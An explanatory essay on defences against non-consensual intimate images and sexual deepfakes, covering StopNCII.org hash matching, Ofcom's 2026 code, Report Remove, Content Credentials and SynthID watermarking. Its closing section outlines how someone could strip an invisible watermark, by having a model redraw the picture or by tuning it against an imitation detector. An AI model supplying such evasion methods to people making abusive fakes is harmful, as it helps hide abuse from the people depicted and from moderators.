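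The nudity requirement excludes some harmful edits. If someone uses AI to remove only a woman's headscarf, she can't list the image, even if it puts her in danger from her family. Sophie Mortimer, who manages the helpline, told the committee that about 1% of its cases that year involved culturally sensitive pictures of this general kind, and that the share was growing.

### Two matches per hundred hashes

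By the end of August 2025, people had opened 743,449 cases and created 1,850,816 hashes, and partners had confirmed 37,772 matches. That November, the UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) reported more than 785,000 cases and two million images, but no new figure for matches. There were probably fewer people than cases, because anyone who wants to add a picture later has to open a new case.

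Dividing matches by hashes gives

37,772 / 1,850,816 ≈ 2.0%.

This does not mean that the success rate is 2%. Many people hash a picture because someone has threatened to post it, or because they fear that someone might. If nobody tries to post it, there is nothing to match, and the person has lost nothing. The success rate would be the number of uploads that partners stopped divided by the number of attempts to upload listed pictures to their services. Nobody knows the second number, because it includes edited copies that the partners failed to recognise.

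Three invented lists show how little the ratio reveals.

| Hashes on the list | Attempts to post on partner sites | Confirmed matches | Matches per hash | Share of attempts stopped |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 2% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 20 | 2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 2% |

The 2% isn't strictly a share of hashes either, because SWGfL counts each confirmed match as one incident and several people may try to post the same picture. One widely copied image could account for hundreds of matches while thousands of other hashes had none.

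The figure also doesn't cover sites outside the scheme. If the former colleague gives up on Instagram and posts the engineer's picture on a pornography site that hasn't joined, SWGfL's numbers don't change.

### Why Bing's count is so much higher

Microsoft's *An update on our approach to tackling intimate image abuse* (2024) reports that the company had used StopNCII.org's hashes to act on 268,899 images in Bing's image search by the end of August 2024. That is seven times as many as SWGfL counted across all partners a year later.

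At the November 2024 hearing, Wright put the number of confirmed matches at about 22,000, while Courtney Gregoire, Microsoft's chief digital safety officer, said that Bing had removed over 350,000 images. SWGfL's count depends on partners sending back tags, so nearly all of Bing's removals must have been missing from it. When the committee's chair asked whether Bing told SWGfL where it had found matching pictures, Gregoire answered that Microsoft was still working out how to share such information. OnlyFans also found the feedback harder to build than the matching, and finished it about two months later.

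The two organisations were also counting different events. A social network checks a picture when someone tries to post it, while Bing checks its index of pictures already on the web, where one photograph may appear on dozens of pages. Gail Kent of Google told the Women and Equalities Committee that 90% of the intimate images people reported to Google had duplicates, usually about 30. If Bing's index had a similar number of copies, its 350,000 removals would represent fewer than 12,000 different pictures.

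Bing's larger number is good evidence that perceptual hashes can find copies at scale, and that a search engine is a useful place to look for them. The pictures were already public, so the 350,000 figure doesn't count uploads that Microsoft prevented. Removing the pictures from search results also left the files where they were.

### When there is no original

SWGfL has acknowledged that people shown in synthetic images often have no original to hash, and that its usual prevention method, in which survivors supply the hashes, can't work for them. This is a serious limitation because the whole service depends on survivors supplying hashes.

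The engineer could use any good copy of the picture, not just the original, but she may be unable to get one. She may not know that the picture exists, or a friend may have seen it in a private group and not saved it. She may also have one version while her former colleague has twenty others.

The most common difficulty is probably that the people depicted don't know the images exist. Mortimer told the committee that people who make sexual fakes often behave like collectors, keeping and swapping pictures without setting out to harm a particular woman. Even among the women who had found out about such images and reported them to the helpline, 53% didn't know who was responsible.

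In harassment and blackmail, however, the abuser often sends the picture to the person it shows. Mortimer described a woman who kept receiving synthetic images of herself and went to the police. The officers insisted that the pictures showed someone who looked like her, although she and her husband said it was her face. She could have hashed the pictures at StopNCII.org without convincing anybody.

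To help people who have no copy of the picture, SWGfL wants to let companies and charities add hashes too. Suppose a stranger posts the engineer's picture on a social network and a colleague reports it. A moderator confirms that it is abusive, and the network removes it and shares the hash. Other partners can then block the picture even if the engineer has never seen it. In the autumn of 2025, SWGfL was testing this exchange with companies and expected to launch it fully soon. It also wants hosts to share hashes as they remove pictures during the first day or two of a viral incident, when copies multiply fastest.

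SWGfL is also planning a Global Clearing Centre, which would coordinate removal requests from charities around the world. Search engines would report the web addresses where they found matching pictures, and the centre would ask the sites or their internet providers to take the files down, which would help with the main weakness of Bing's removals. In November 2025 the UK Safer Internet Centre described the centre as a pilot still in development.

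Shared industry hashes would probably do more to contain AI-made images than any improvement to PDQ, because someone else can supply a copy of the image when the woman depicted doesn't have one. But they can only stop later uploads, after someone has posted the picture and someone else has recognised it as abuse.

Microsoft (2025) told the committee's chair in a letter that abusive pictures may be indistinguishable from ordinary adult content unless someone provides information about consent. A colleague who knows the engineer can provide that information, but on a pornography site where nobody knows her, a realistic face swap may look like any other clip, giving moderators no reason to hash it.

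The Clearing Centre would also need cooperation from sites that have ignored such requests before. Wright gave the example of a man sentenced in 2021 who had extorted images from more than 200 people. The helpline reported 162,000 of those images, and about 4,000 were still online three years later.

### False submissions

Anyone can lie on StopNCII.org's form. For example, a man could hash a newspaper photograph of a politician, or a business rival's advertisement, and claim that it is a nude image of himself. SWGfL receives only the hash, so it can't check whether the claim is true.

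Kent said Google had not joined by November 2024 partly because it couldn't tell whether a hash came from an intimate image, and a search engine that automatically removed a picture of current events would do real damage. Google Search has since adopted the hashes. Microsoft had been more willing to take that risk. Gregoire said Bing had chosen to trust that SWGfL was talking with victims, but a person can complete a case without speaking to anyone.

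SWGfL replies that it has no evidence of malicious use or systematic false positives, and that none of its partners has given negative feedback about false positives. It also relies on the eligibility questions and the partners' moderators. The reply is plausible, if incomplete, because a planted hash has no effect until someone uploads a matching picture, which a moderator can then clear.

Still, an absence of complaints from partners is weak evidence of precision, because a person whose lawful picture is removed may never learn that a hash was the reason. The share of matches that partners confirmed as abuse is a better guide. SWGfL says it publishes this share, and its tags record false positives as well as confirmed abuse, but the figure can only cover matches that partners report back.

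Any complaint system is also likely to attract some abuse. Gregoire said that 50% to 60% of the reports Microsoft receives through its general reporting system are unactionable, and that some come from bots trying to suppress coverage of real events. A hash list is less convenient to abuse than a report button, because the attacker has to wait for an upload and can't be sure it will match.

SWGfL is introducing a tag for hashes that a platform or trusted charity has confirmed, so that small companies, which may have no moderators to catch mistakes, can give those hashes priority. In *Strengthening our approach to tackling non-consensual intimate imagery* (2026), Microsoft similarly uses what it calls validated hashes as it extends hash matching to Teams Free, OneDrive and Xbox, and promises users a way to appeal.

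This caution leaves the blackmail victim somewhat less protected. If the engineer hashes the picture before her former colleague posts it, her hash stays unconfirmed until a partner finds a matching upload or she shows the picture to a charity. A site that acts only on confirmed hashes would therefore miss the first post, which the service was built to prevent. The definition of a verified hash that Ofcom uses is even narrower if read literally, because it excludes a hash that a partner tags only after it has entered the database.

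People also use OneDrive to store private files. If the engineer keeps the picture as evidence and her phone backs up to OneDrive, her own copy could match once the hash has been validated. Human review and a quick appeal would therefore matter more on OneDrive than on a public website.

### What a leaked hash could reveal

StopNCII.org's promise of privacy depends partly on the assumption that nobody can turn a hash back into a picture. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* describes how researchers rebuilt approximate portraits of celebrities from four kinds of hash, including PDQ and PhotoDNA. The portraits often had the right hair colour and face shape. The researchers concluded that services should treat hashes almost as carefully as the pictures.

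The PDQ result is less alarming than it sounds. On average, the PDQ hashes of the rebuilt portraits agreed with those of the originals in 54.8% of their bits, compared with about half for two unrelated pictures. The researchers treat even 50% agreement as half of the picture's features recovered, but random guessing would do as well. Some of the best results were much closer to the originals, and PhotoDNA hashes revealed more than PDQ hashes did. The researchers tested only faces, so it remains unclear how much a leaked hash would reveal about a nude picture or whether a stranger could identify the person in it.

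The researchers propose private set intersection, a cryptographic method for comparing two lists without revealing either in full. A company would learn which listed hashes matched pictures on its servers but would not see the rest of the list. In that form the method finds only identical hashes, so it would need to be extended to tolerate small differences between hashes, as perceptual hashing does. The researchers also had not yet designed a version fast enough for services that store billions of pictures.

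Until then, they suggest that people hash only pictures that are already online or that they seriously expect someone to post. That still includes pictures a blackmailer is threatening to publish, and the danger of publication is surely greater than that of a leaked hash. The risk of a leak is a better argument against hashing every private picture on one's phone as a precaution.

### Services for under-18s

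People who were under 18 in the picture have to use other services. In Britain, the main one is Report Remove. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material from the internet, has run it with the children's helpline Childline since June 2021. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs Take It Down, which is separate from the 2025 federal law of the same name. SWGfL gave NCMEC the technology in 2022.

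| | StopNCII.org | Report Remove | Take It Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Adults shown as adults, in any country | Under-18s in the UK | People shown when under 18 |
| What they submit | A hash | The picture, video or web address | A hash |
| Who sees the picture before listing | Nobody | An IWF analyst | Nobody |
| Reported use | Over 785,000 cases by November 2025 | 1,894 reports in 2025 | Over 48,000 reports in 2023 |

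Report Remove has two advantages for generated pictures. A child can submit a web address, so a girl who finds a fake of herself online doesn't need to save a copy. And because an analyst looks at the picture before its hash goes to companies, even a small host can act on the hash with some confidence. But the child has to let a stranger see the picture. This is easier to justify for children because the material is illegal whether or not they agreed to it, so the analyst doesn't have to ask about consent.

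IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026) counts 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which a child believed that at least some of the imagery was fake, against 397 in all of 2025, so the rate has more than doubled. Some of that increase may reflect a change to the form, which has let children label imagery as "faked" only since 2025. The label covers ordinary photo editing as well as AI. Analysts confirmed illegal imagery in 268 of the 420 reports, but they did not assess whether it was fake.

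IWF's *Analysis of Report Remove* found that boys aged 14 to 17 were the largest group using the service in 2025, and that 79% of the illegal images showed boys. About a third of the reports that led to action mentioned sextortion, and almost all of those came from boys. Analysts noted that they mostly see girls in the rest of their work. They also said that some blackmailers now make fake nudes of children who never sent real ones.

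These numbers fit the missing-original problem. A service that waits for the person depicted to come forward will hear more often from a boy whose blackmailer has contacted him than from a girl whose classmates are passing around a fake. IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s*, from October 2026, reports that the year's sextortion cases had already passed the 2025 total and that 95% of them involved boys.

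The evidence is much thinner for adults. StopNCII.org doesn't collect names or contact details, and its published totals don't separate men from women or blackmail from other abuse. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* cites research by Qin and colleagues on how people who share intimate pictures protect themselves. The people studied worried that someone could trace a hash back to them. StopNCII.org keeps visitors' internet addresses for up to 30 days but doesn't link them to cases, which should ease part of that worry if people know about it.

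Clearer explanations would help. On Take It Down, the description of what happens to a selected file disappeared after about 15 seconds, which is too short for a frightened fourteen-year-old.

### Registering a face

All of these services list particular pictures. If the engineer could list her face instead, she could register before anyone made a picture of her, and new poses and backgrounds would no longer matter. Likeness detection services work roughly this way. A person supplies reference images, software reduces the face to a set of numbers called a template, and a host compares that template with the faces in users' uploads.

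The host would learn from a match that the engineer may be in the picture, but not whether the picture is abusive. Her conference talks and holiday photos would match too. The host would need a second program to detect nudity, and would then have to ask her whether she had consented. With StopNCII.org, she answers that question once, when she creates the hash.

False matches would also be harder to deal with. Suppose that the chance of two different people's faces matching is one in a million, and that 100,000 people have registered. Both numbers are invented. The chance that a picture of an unregistered person matches somebody on the list is

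1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

Nearly one in ten lawful nude pictures with a visible face would need checking. A moderator can immediately rule out a photograph of a harbour, but may not be able to tell the engineer from a pornographic performer who looks like her. The police officers in Mortimer's example made this mistake even with the woman in front of them.

Everyone who appears in an upload loses some privacy, because the host has to analyse their faces to find out whether they are on the list. For the engineer, a leaked face template would be worse than a leaked picture hash, because she can't change her face as she would a password, and the template could help someone find her in any collection of photographs, while the hash describes only one picture.

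The service would also have to make sure that people register only themselves. Otherwise a stalker could submit a woman's face and receive an alert whenever she appeared in a new picture. The obvious safeguard is to check identity documents, which would end the anonymity that StopNCII.org now offers.

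## The UK hash-matching code of 2026

SWGfL can offer its hash list to companies but can't make them check it, whereas Ofcom has more leverage. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires websites and search engines to protect people in the UK from illegal content, and Ofcom writes the codes of practice that describe how. Since 30 September 2026, the code for social networks, pornography sites and similar services has included a measure called ICU C14, which says certain hosts should use hash matching to find intimate images shared without consent. ICS C8 is the equivalent measure for search engines.

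Ofcom proposed the measures in June 2025 as part of a larger package. It moved them ahead of the rest after the prime minister promised in February 2026 to act quickly against this kind of abuse, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Explanatory memorandum* (2026).

### Which hosts and pictures it covers

ICU C14 applies to hosts where users can generate, upload or share pictures or videos. It covers a host with a high risk of intimate image abuse that also meets one of these conditions:

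- its main purpose is to host or spread pornography
- it has more than 700,000 monthly users in the UK
- it stores or shares files

Services that Ofcom classes as large are in scope even if their risk is only medium.

Size therefore matters less for pornography sites than for most other hosts. The measure covers a small site full of fake nudes but not a general discussion forum with 600,000 UK users, even if the forum's members often swap such pictures. Hosts also assess their own risk, so one that underestimates it may wrongly conclude that the measure doesn't apply.

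Among search services, the measure covers large general search engines whatever their risk level, because Ofcom concluded that image results can spread the abuse widely. A search engine may be allowed to lower a matched image in its rankings instead of removing it, since Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) mentions "deprioritisation" of results.

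On all the other hosts, the measure leaves out private messages and applies only to content that people in the UK may come across.

### What a host should do

The code's default is perceptual hashing. A host may use cryptographic hashing for videos if its hash list, like StopNCII.org's, doesn't support anything better, so trimmed copies can go undetected even when the host fully complies with the code.

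The host should check everything already on its service within a reasonable time. It should check new uploads before UK users can see them or as soon as practicable afterwards, so a listed picture may be public briefly.

According to *Illegal Content*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, Ofcom recommends that a host use an outside hash database unless its own is at least as good. The host should keep the database up to date and secure. When it learns of an abusive picture whose hash is missing, it should take reasonable steps to add the hash to every database it uses. This could supply the industry hashes that SWGfL wants for people who have no copy of the picture.

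Ofcom leaves each host to set its own match threshold. The host has to strike "an appropriate balance between precision and recall", taking into account its risk of intimate image abuse, the share of its matches that are false, and how well it catches those mistakes. It should write down how it chose the balance and review the system's performance at least every six months.

The invented figures below show how much this allows hosts to differ. Each host receives 1,000 uploads of listed abusive pictures, some of them edited, but Host B uses a much looser threshold than Host A.

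| | Host A | Host B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Abusive uploads flagged | 500 | 800 |
| Harmless uploads flagged | 20 | 800 |
| Precision | 96% | 50% |
| Recall | 50% | 80% |

Either host could comply if it had good reasons and wrote them down. But neither would know its recall, because a system doesn't record the pictures it fails to recognise. The draft guidance therefore advises hosts to review content their systems didn't flag, such as pictures that users reported, and to count any that the system should have caught as false negatives.

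### One upload, two kinds of hash

Suppose a stranger uploads a recompressed copy of the engineer's fake nude to a social network covered by the code. The copy's PDQ hash differs by six bits from a hash on the network's list, well within Meta's recommended threshold of 31.

If someone verified the hash when adding it and the network has enough confidence in its system, the network may treat the upload as illegal and remove it without anyone looking at it. If the network lacks that confidence, it should review the picture first. In either case, human moderators should check an appropriate proportion of all matches, and the uploader can appeal.

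If the engineer submitted the hash herself through StopNCII.org, it is unverified. When the network first finds a match, it should treat the match only as a reason to suspect abuse, and should review the picture before deciding. The network may remove later matches automatically, even though the hash still counts as unverified.

A nudity detector could do that first review instead of a moderator. Under Ofcom's draft guidance, a host may need human review if it has no automated way to tell whether the picture is intimate. The detector would catch a false submission based on a newspaper photograph, but not one based on a pornographic performer's lawful picture, because it can't detect whether the performer consented.

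The first-match rule also has a small gap. If someone has falsely listed the performer's picture, a moderator may review the first matching copy and see that it is lawful. The host should remove a hash once it has determined that the source picture isn't abusive. With perceptual matching, however, the moderator can determine this from the upload only if the two hashes match exactly, and even recompression can prevent that. If they don't match exactly and the host has no other reason to believe that the hash is wrong, the hash stays on the list. The next match is then no longer a first match, so the code would let a sufficiently confident host remove that copy automatically.

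Ofcom had good reason to require an exact match. Without that condition, a harmless picture whose hash happened to fall within 31 bits of that of the engineer's fake could cause her hash to be removed from the list. A host could catch further mistakes by continuing to review every match with a hash that has already produced one.

The rule applies separately to each configuration of the software. If the network loosens its threshold after a six-monthly review, the next match with each unverified hash again counts as a first match.

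### Using something other than hash matching

In a written statement recorded by Parallel Parliament, the minister Kanishka Narayan described "a clear legal expectation" that hosts use perceptual hash matching "or demonstrably equivalent tools". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology describes the law more exactly, saying that the measures in a code are not mandatory and that this amendment creates no new statutory duties. A host that follows the code counts as having met the corresponding duties in the Act. Failing to follow it is not in itself a breach of the law, but Ofcom and the courts must take the code into account where it is relevant.

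A host that uses another method must keep a record of it, explain how it meets the Act's duties and, according to Ofcom, prove that it works equally well. Companies that breach their legal duties can be fined up to 10% of global annual revenue.

It is hard to say what would count as proof, since nobody knows how many abusive uploads hash matching stops. One plausible alternative is for a pornography site to check the identity and consent of everyone shown before it publishes anything. For AI-made images, this could work better than a hash list because it would also stop pictures that nobody has listed. A clip with the engineer's face on a performer's body should fail the check, because the face wouldn't match the performer's identity documents. A social network with millions of casual users probably couldn't check uploads this way.

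### The first months of enforcement

Ofcom opened an enforcement programme on 9 September, three weeks before the measures took effect. Its *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) reports that by 26 October Ofcom had contacted 25 services it considered high-risk. Several were connecting to StopNCII.org, and several others had blocked visitors from the UK.

On 26 October Ofcom also opened investigations into whether the providers of two pornography services had failed in their duties under the Act. It withheld the names because of the nature of the sites, presumably to avoid advertising them. It plans to contact more small, high-risk services and help them set up hash matching.

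If a site blocks British visitors, the engineer's colleagues are less likely to come across the picture. But the file stays online for everyone else, and anyone who saves a copy can post it on a site that serves the UK.

None of this shows whether fewer people now see these images. The government's memorandum acknowledges a lack of robust quantitative evidence about the measures' effects, and Ofcom gave great weight to harms that it couldn't put in monetary terms. The Foundation for Information Policy Research (FIPR, 2026) told Ofcom in February that nobody had established whether upload filters prevent harm. Bing's removals don't settle this, because a count of copies found doesn't measure harm. Ofcom plans to report in summer 2027 on the industry's progress in protecting women and girls, which may be the first chance to see some results.

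### New pictures, and the stricter rule for children

The government and Ofcom both say that the measure covers sexual deepfakes, and a host should indeed match a listed deepfake as it would a listed photograph. But matching detects only listed pictures and near copies, so if the former colleague has made twenty versions and the engineer has hashed one, it will probably miss most of the others.

ICU C14 also covers pictures that users generate on the service itself, so a social network with a built-in image generator should check the generator's output as well as uploads. These checks will rarely find a match, because each generated picture is new.

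Ofcom has gone further for child sexual abuse material. In June 2025 it proposed that some services should assess whether automated tools could find "previously undetected" material of this kind. The stricter rules in Ofcom's *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026), published on 16 November, recommend technology that detects images nobody has identified before. This technology is usually a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to estimate what a picture shows, so it doesn't need a list of known images.

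The Online Safety Act doesn't rank child abuse images and intimate images differently. The Women and Equalities Committee quoted the minister Jess Phillips in a letter asking how services should treat the two. She had said that terrorism, child abuse and the sharing of intimate images "have the same level in the Act".

The main reason for the difference is probably consent. It is legally irrelevant in pictures of children but decisive in pictures of adults, and a classifier can't detect it. Graham Smith, a lawyer at Bird & Bird, argues in SCL's *Ofcom's Proactive Technology Measures* (2025) that automated detection has a similar problem with many offences, because whether a post is illegal can depend on information from outside the platform, which the software doesn't have.

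This is a good reason not to let a classifier remove adult nudity automatically, but a weaker reason not to use one at all. A host could use a classifier to choose which pictures a moderator reviews, such as nudes that carry a generator's watermark and come from new accounts. The moderator often could not tell whether the person pictured had consented, but might recognise a caption that names the engineer and her employer as a sign of abuse.

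The two rules differ most clearly around the age of eighteen. If a boy posts fake nudes of two classmates, one seventeen and the other eighteen, a host with the newer tools might catch the picture of the seventeen-year-old on its first upload but would have no comparable way to catch the picture of the eighteen-year-old. Classifiers will also sometimes misjudge ages that close together.

### Objections and Ofcom's answers

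#### Technical feasibility

A host should match hashes "where technically feasible", and the host initially decides what is feasible. ICU C14 calls for a written record of the balance between precision and recall, but not of any claim that matching is impossible. A host could therefore skip matching, claim that it wasn't feasible, and still argue that it had followed the code.

Cost alone should rarely justify that claim, since OnlyFans needed little work to start matching and Ofcom estimated yearly maintenance at between £5,000 and £88,000. Ofcom could reduce the problem by asking hosts for their reasons and regularly reviewing them.

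#### Private and encrypted messages

Ofcom names instant messaging as one of two particularly high-risk sectors, and its enforcement programme focuses on both. Yet ICU C14 does not cover private messages, which the ten perpetrators interviewed for *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* used most often to share their images.

The distinction between public and private doesn't depend on encryption. According to IWF, Ofcom has confirmed that people can share content publicly even on an end-to-end encrypted service, where the company can't read what users send. A large encrypted channel that anyone can join might therefore be in scope. But Ofcom told TechRadar (*Ofcom wants to double down on file monitoring in 2026*) that its proposals "do not recommend services break end-to-end encryption". Robin Wilton of the Internet Society said the alternative to breaking encryption would be to scan files on the user's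 device before they are encrypted.

So an encrypted service would have to either scan pictures on people's phones or argue that matching isn't technically feasible. Many will surely argue that it isn't feasible. There are good reasons to keep private messages private, and scanning everyone's phone to find listed pictures would be a serious intrusion. But Ofcom's choice leaves one of the main ways of sharing AI-made images almost unaffected.

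#### The burden on survivors

Zoe Watts and Amanda Stanhope, whose former partners raped them while they were unconscious and took pictures, told STV News that the measures were a step forward but fell well short. Watts said the measures did not cover women in their position, many of whom now search the internet for pictures they have never seen. She wants the sites and their moderators to take responsibility.

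Jess Smith, Ofcom's principal for online safety, replied that people would need to report a picture only once, because every site in scope could then receive the hash. That would be a real improvement for someone who would otherwise spend months finding copies. But it doesn't address Watts's complaint, and each version of an AI-made image would need its own report. When ITV News asked about the millions of abusive images still online, Ofcom admitted that companies' compliance was "not where we would want it to be".

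#### Lawful pictures

Open Rights Group's *Ofcom File Scanning* (2025) warns that a database of unverified images creates a high risk of abuse. The government's memorandum reports the same concern among the roughly 50 organisations and people who commented on the measures. ICU C14 addresses it through review at the first match and removal of wrong hashes. These safeguards are sensible, but a careless host could still remove a performer's lawful picture in the way described above.

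Smith makes a deeper objection based on human rights law, under which people should be able to foresee how a rule will affect what they publish. He was writing mainly about Ofcom's broader proposals for automated detection, but ICU C14 also calls for an "appropriate" balance and an "appropriate" proportion of human review, without giving a number for either. In the invented example, a performer whose picture resembled a listed one would be much safer on Host A than on Host B, but could not know that beforehand.

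Ofcom had acknowledged that the broader proposals could affect free expression very differently from one service to another, but judged the interference proportionate given the severity of the harms and the safeguards. In its draft guidance on human review, Ofcom also tells hosts to consider how a mistake would harm the user, including through lost subscriptions or advertising income. That should lead to more human checks on sites where performers earn their living.

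A fixed limit on false positives would make the rule more predictable, but Ofcom would have to choose it without good data from real hosts. Ofcom could instead require hosts to publish their thresholds and error rates. Performers could then compare sites, and Ofcom would learn what limit is achievable.

### Removal within 48 hours of a report

Parliament has also changed the law so that when someone reports an intimate image shared without consent, platforms must remove it within 48 hours. This duty could apply to a newly generated picture that no hash list contains, as long as someone reports it. The host can then add the picture's hash to the list, so that ICU C14 covers later copies.

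In September Ofcom said it would consult by the end of 2026 on changing its codes to reflect the new duty. Hosts will need to know what a valid report must contain, who may send one, and how to deal with false reports. ICU C14 took effect fifteen months after consultation began, even though Ofcom hurried it. At the same pace, a code change put out for consultation in December 2026 would take effect in March 2028, although the duty itself could bind companies sooner.

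The deadline would work best against a picture that the abuser posts only once. Suppose the former colleague posts his twenty versions one at a time, putting up the next as soon as the host removes the previous one. If the engineer reports each version immediately and the host always takes the full 48 hours, a fake nude of her will be online for 40 days without the host missing a deadline.

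## Content Credentials and invisible watermarks on generated pictures

The generator adds provenance marks as it makes a picture, so they don't depend on someone finding it first, as hash lists and removal requests do. If the former colleague uses a generator that marks its output to make twenty versions of the fake nude of the engineer, all twenty carry the mark before anyone else has seen them.

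A generated picture may be marked with a signed record (Content Credentials), an invisible watermark, or both. A signed record can hold much more detail than a watermark but is much easier to lose.

### How a generator signs a picture

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, maintains the standard for Content Credentials. A generator that follows the standard writes *assertions*, or statements about the picture, such as that an AI model created it. If the former colleague uploaded the engineer's portrait for editing, the record can also list the portrait as an *ingredient*.

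The software then has to tie these statements to this particular file. As imgkey, a technical site, explains, it computes a cryptographic hash of the file's bytes and a hash of each assertion, and collects them in a *claim*. The hash of the file has to leave out the space that holds the record itself. The software signs the claim with a private key that only the company should have. If *h* is the hash function, *a₁* to *aₙ* are the assertions and *F* is the file, then

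*C* = (*h*(*a₁*), …, *h*(*aₙ*), *h*(*F*)) and *s* = Sign(*C*, private key).

In C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, the assertions, claim and signature together form a *manifest*.

To check the picture, a program looks for the latest manifest and uses the company's public key to confirm that *s* is a valid signature of *C*. It checks the time-stamp and whether the certificate is still valid, then checks the assertions and any ingredients. Finally, it hashes the file and compares the result with *h*(*F*). This last check fails if even a single bit of the picture has changed.

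The signature shows only that someone with a certain key signed the claim. A *certificate* links the key to a company, with an outside authority vouching for the key's owner. Since anyone could make a certificate in Google's name, the program also needs a *trust list* of acceptable signers. C2PA (2025) has a second list for the authorities that supply time-stamps, which let people verify a signature long after it was made.

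All of this establishes who signed the record, but the signer could still be wrong or dishonest. Suppose the former colleague displays the fake nude on a good monitor and photographs it with a camera that signs its pictures. The record would correctly show that a camera took the photograph, and a careless viewer might conclude the scene was real.

### After a screenshot

The record is easy to lose because it is stored beside the picture in the file. A screenshot copies only what is on the screen into a new file, without the record. The table shows what a checking program would find after several ordinary events.

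| What happens to the picture | What the program finds |
|---|---|
| Someone copies the file exactly | A valid record |
| Someone edits it in software that supports the standard | A new valid record, with the old picture as an ingredient |
| Someone edits it in other software that leaves the old record in place | A record that no longer matches the file |
| Someone takes a screenshot | No record |
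| A host removes the metadata on upload | No record |

The last two results are the same as those for an ordinary holiday photo that never had a record, so a host can't treat a missing record as suspicious.

People can remove Content Credentials without meaning to. When The Decoder downloaded a video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator, the site's download button kept the credentials, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a file without them.

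The standard partly remedies the loss of a signed record with what imgkey calls a soft binding. The generator also puts a watermark in the pixels or stores a perceptual fingerprint of the picture, and a service can use either to find the lost record. Recovery therefore depends on how well the watermark or fingerprint survives.

### How an invisible watermark works

A watermarking system has an *encoder*, which changes the pixels slightly, and a *detector*, which looks for the change. A simple version shows why the designer has to make trade-offs.

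An encoder can watermark a greyscale picture of 10,000 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 255, using a secret list of plus and minus signs, one per pixel, chosen by coin toss. It adds a small amount *s* to the brightness of each pixel with a plus and subtracts *s* from each pixel with a minus. The detector subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel's brightness, multiplies the difference by the pixel's secret sign, and averages the results.

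In an unmarked picture the pluses and minuses nearly cancel. If pixels typically differ from the average brightness by 20, the detector's score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 20/√10,000 = 0.2. In a marked picture the mean is *s*. Suppose the detector reports a watermark whenever the score exceeds 0.62, which is 3.1 standard deviations above zero. It will then wrongly report a watermark in about one unmarked picture in a thousand, and will miss marked pictures at these rates:

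| Strength *s*, in brightness levels | Marked pictures missed |
|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 73% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 1.5 | 0.0005% |

A stronger mark is easier to detect but also easier to see, especially in a plain area such as a studio backdrop. Raising the detector's threshold would reduce false detections but miss more marked pictures. Cropping also defeats the toy system. If someone cuts one column from the left edge, every pixel shifts by one, the secret signs no longer line up, and the score falls to around zero.

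SynthID, Google's watermark, replaces the secret list with two neural networks. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, describe how Google trains them together. If *f* is the encoder, *g* is the detector and *τ* is a randomly chosen edit, training tries to make

*g*(*τ*(*f*(*x*))) = "marked" and *g*(*τ*(*x*)) = "unmarked"

for as many pictures *x* and edits as possible, while keeping the visible difference between *x* and *f*(*x*) below a fixed limit. The networks see many edited pictures in training, so they can learn marks that survive being moved or resized.

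The watermark can also carry a message, or *payload*, such as a number identifying the model that made the picture or the company that was using that model. A longer payload is harder to recover from an edited picture, unless the encoder makes the watermark more visible.

### SynthID's test results

By October 2025 Google had used SynthID on more than ten billion images and video frames. Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version that Google offers to partner companies. They watermarked 10,000 photographs, applied 30 kinds of everyday edits, and set the detector so that it would wrongly report a watermark in 0.1% of unmarked pictures. The table compares SynthID-O with WAM, a watermark from Meta, and the older StegaStamp.

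| Edits | SynthID-O | WAM | StegaStamp |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 30 kinds, at random strengths | 99.98% | 90.62% | 72% |
| Spatial edits, at random strengths | 99.98% | 84.34% | 25% |
| Combined edits, at their harshest | 98.06% | 55.96% | 27% |

These are excellent results for SynthID-O, even considering that Google tested its own product. Spatial edits defeat the toy system, and trimming 5% from each edge usually hides a picture from PDQ. Raters also found fewer visible flaws in SynthID-O's output than in any competitor's. StegaStamp was rated worst, although it detected every picture in several of the other edit categories.

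At the false detection rate of 0.1%, a billion unmarked uploads would produce a million false detections. Google may use a different setting in its own services, and Gowal and colleagues write that they care most about rates far below 1%. They also suggest letting the detector abstain when the evidence is weak.

Reading the payload is harder than detecting the watermark. After random edits, the detector read 99.59% of SynthID-O's 136 payload bits correctly. If errors were independent, it would read the whole payload correctly in only 0.9959¹³⁶ ≈ 57% of pictures, though real errors probably cluster in the most damaged ones. After the harshest combined edits, it read 89.46% of the bits correctly, which leaves an average of about 14 wrong bits per picture. An encoder can repeat information so that a few errors don't matter. A payload that identifies a customer needs that protection, since one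 wrong bit could identify somebody else.

### Removing and forging watermarks

The edits in Google's test were the kind people make without thinking about watermarks. Someone who wants a fake nude to pass as real could try to remove the watermark deliberately. They could have another image model redraw the picture almost unchanged, which may remove the mark. They could also train their own imitation of the detector and adjust the picture until the imitation no longer finds a watermark, in the hope that the real detector will miss it too.

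Gowal and colleagues say they made SynthID robust against weak versions of the redrawing attack, but they publish no success rates for any attack, so the 99.98% doesn't apply to people trying to remove the mark. They aim to make attacks without inside knowledge computationally infeasible "at scale". That goal is sensible against a propaganda operation that needs thousands of unmarked pictures, but less so against the former colleague, who needs only one.

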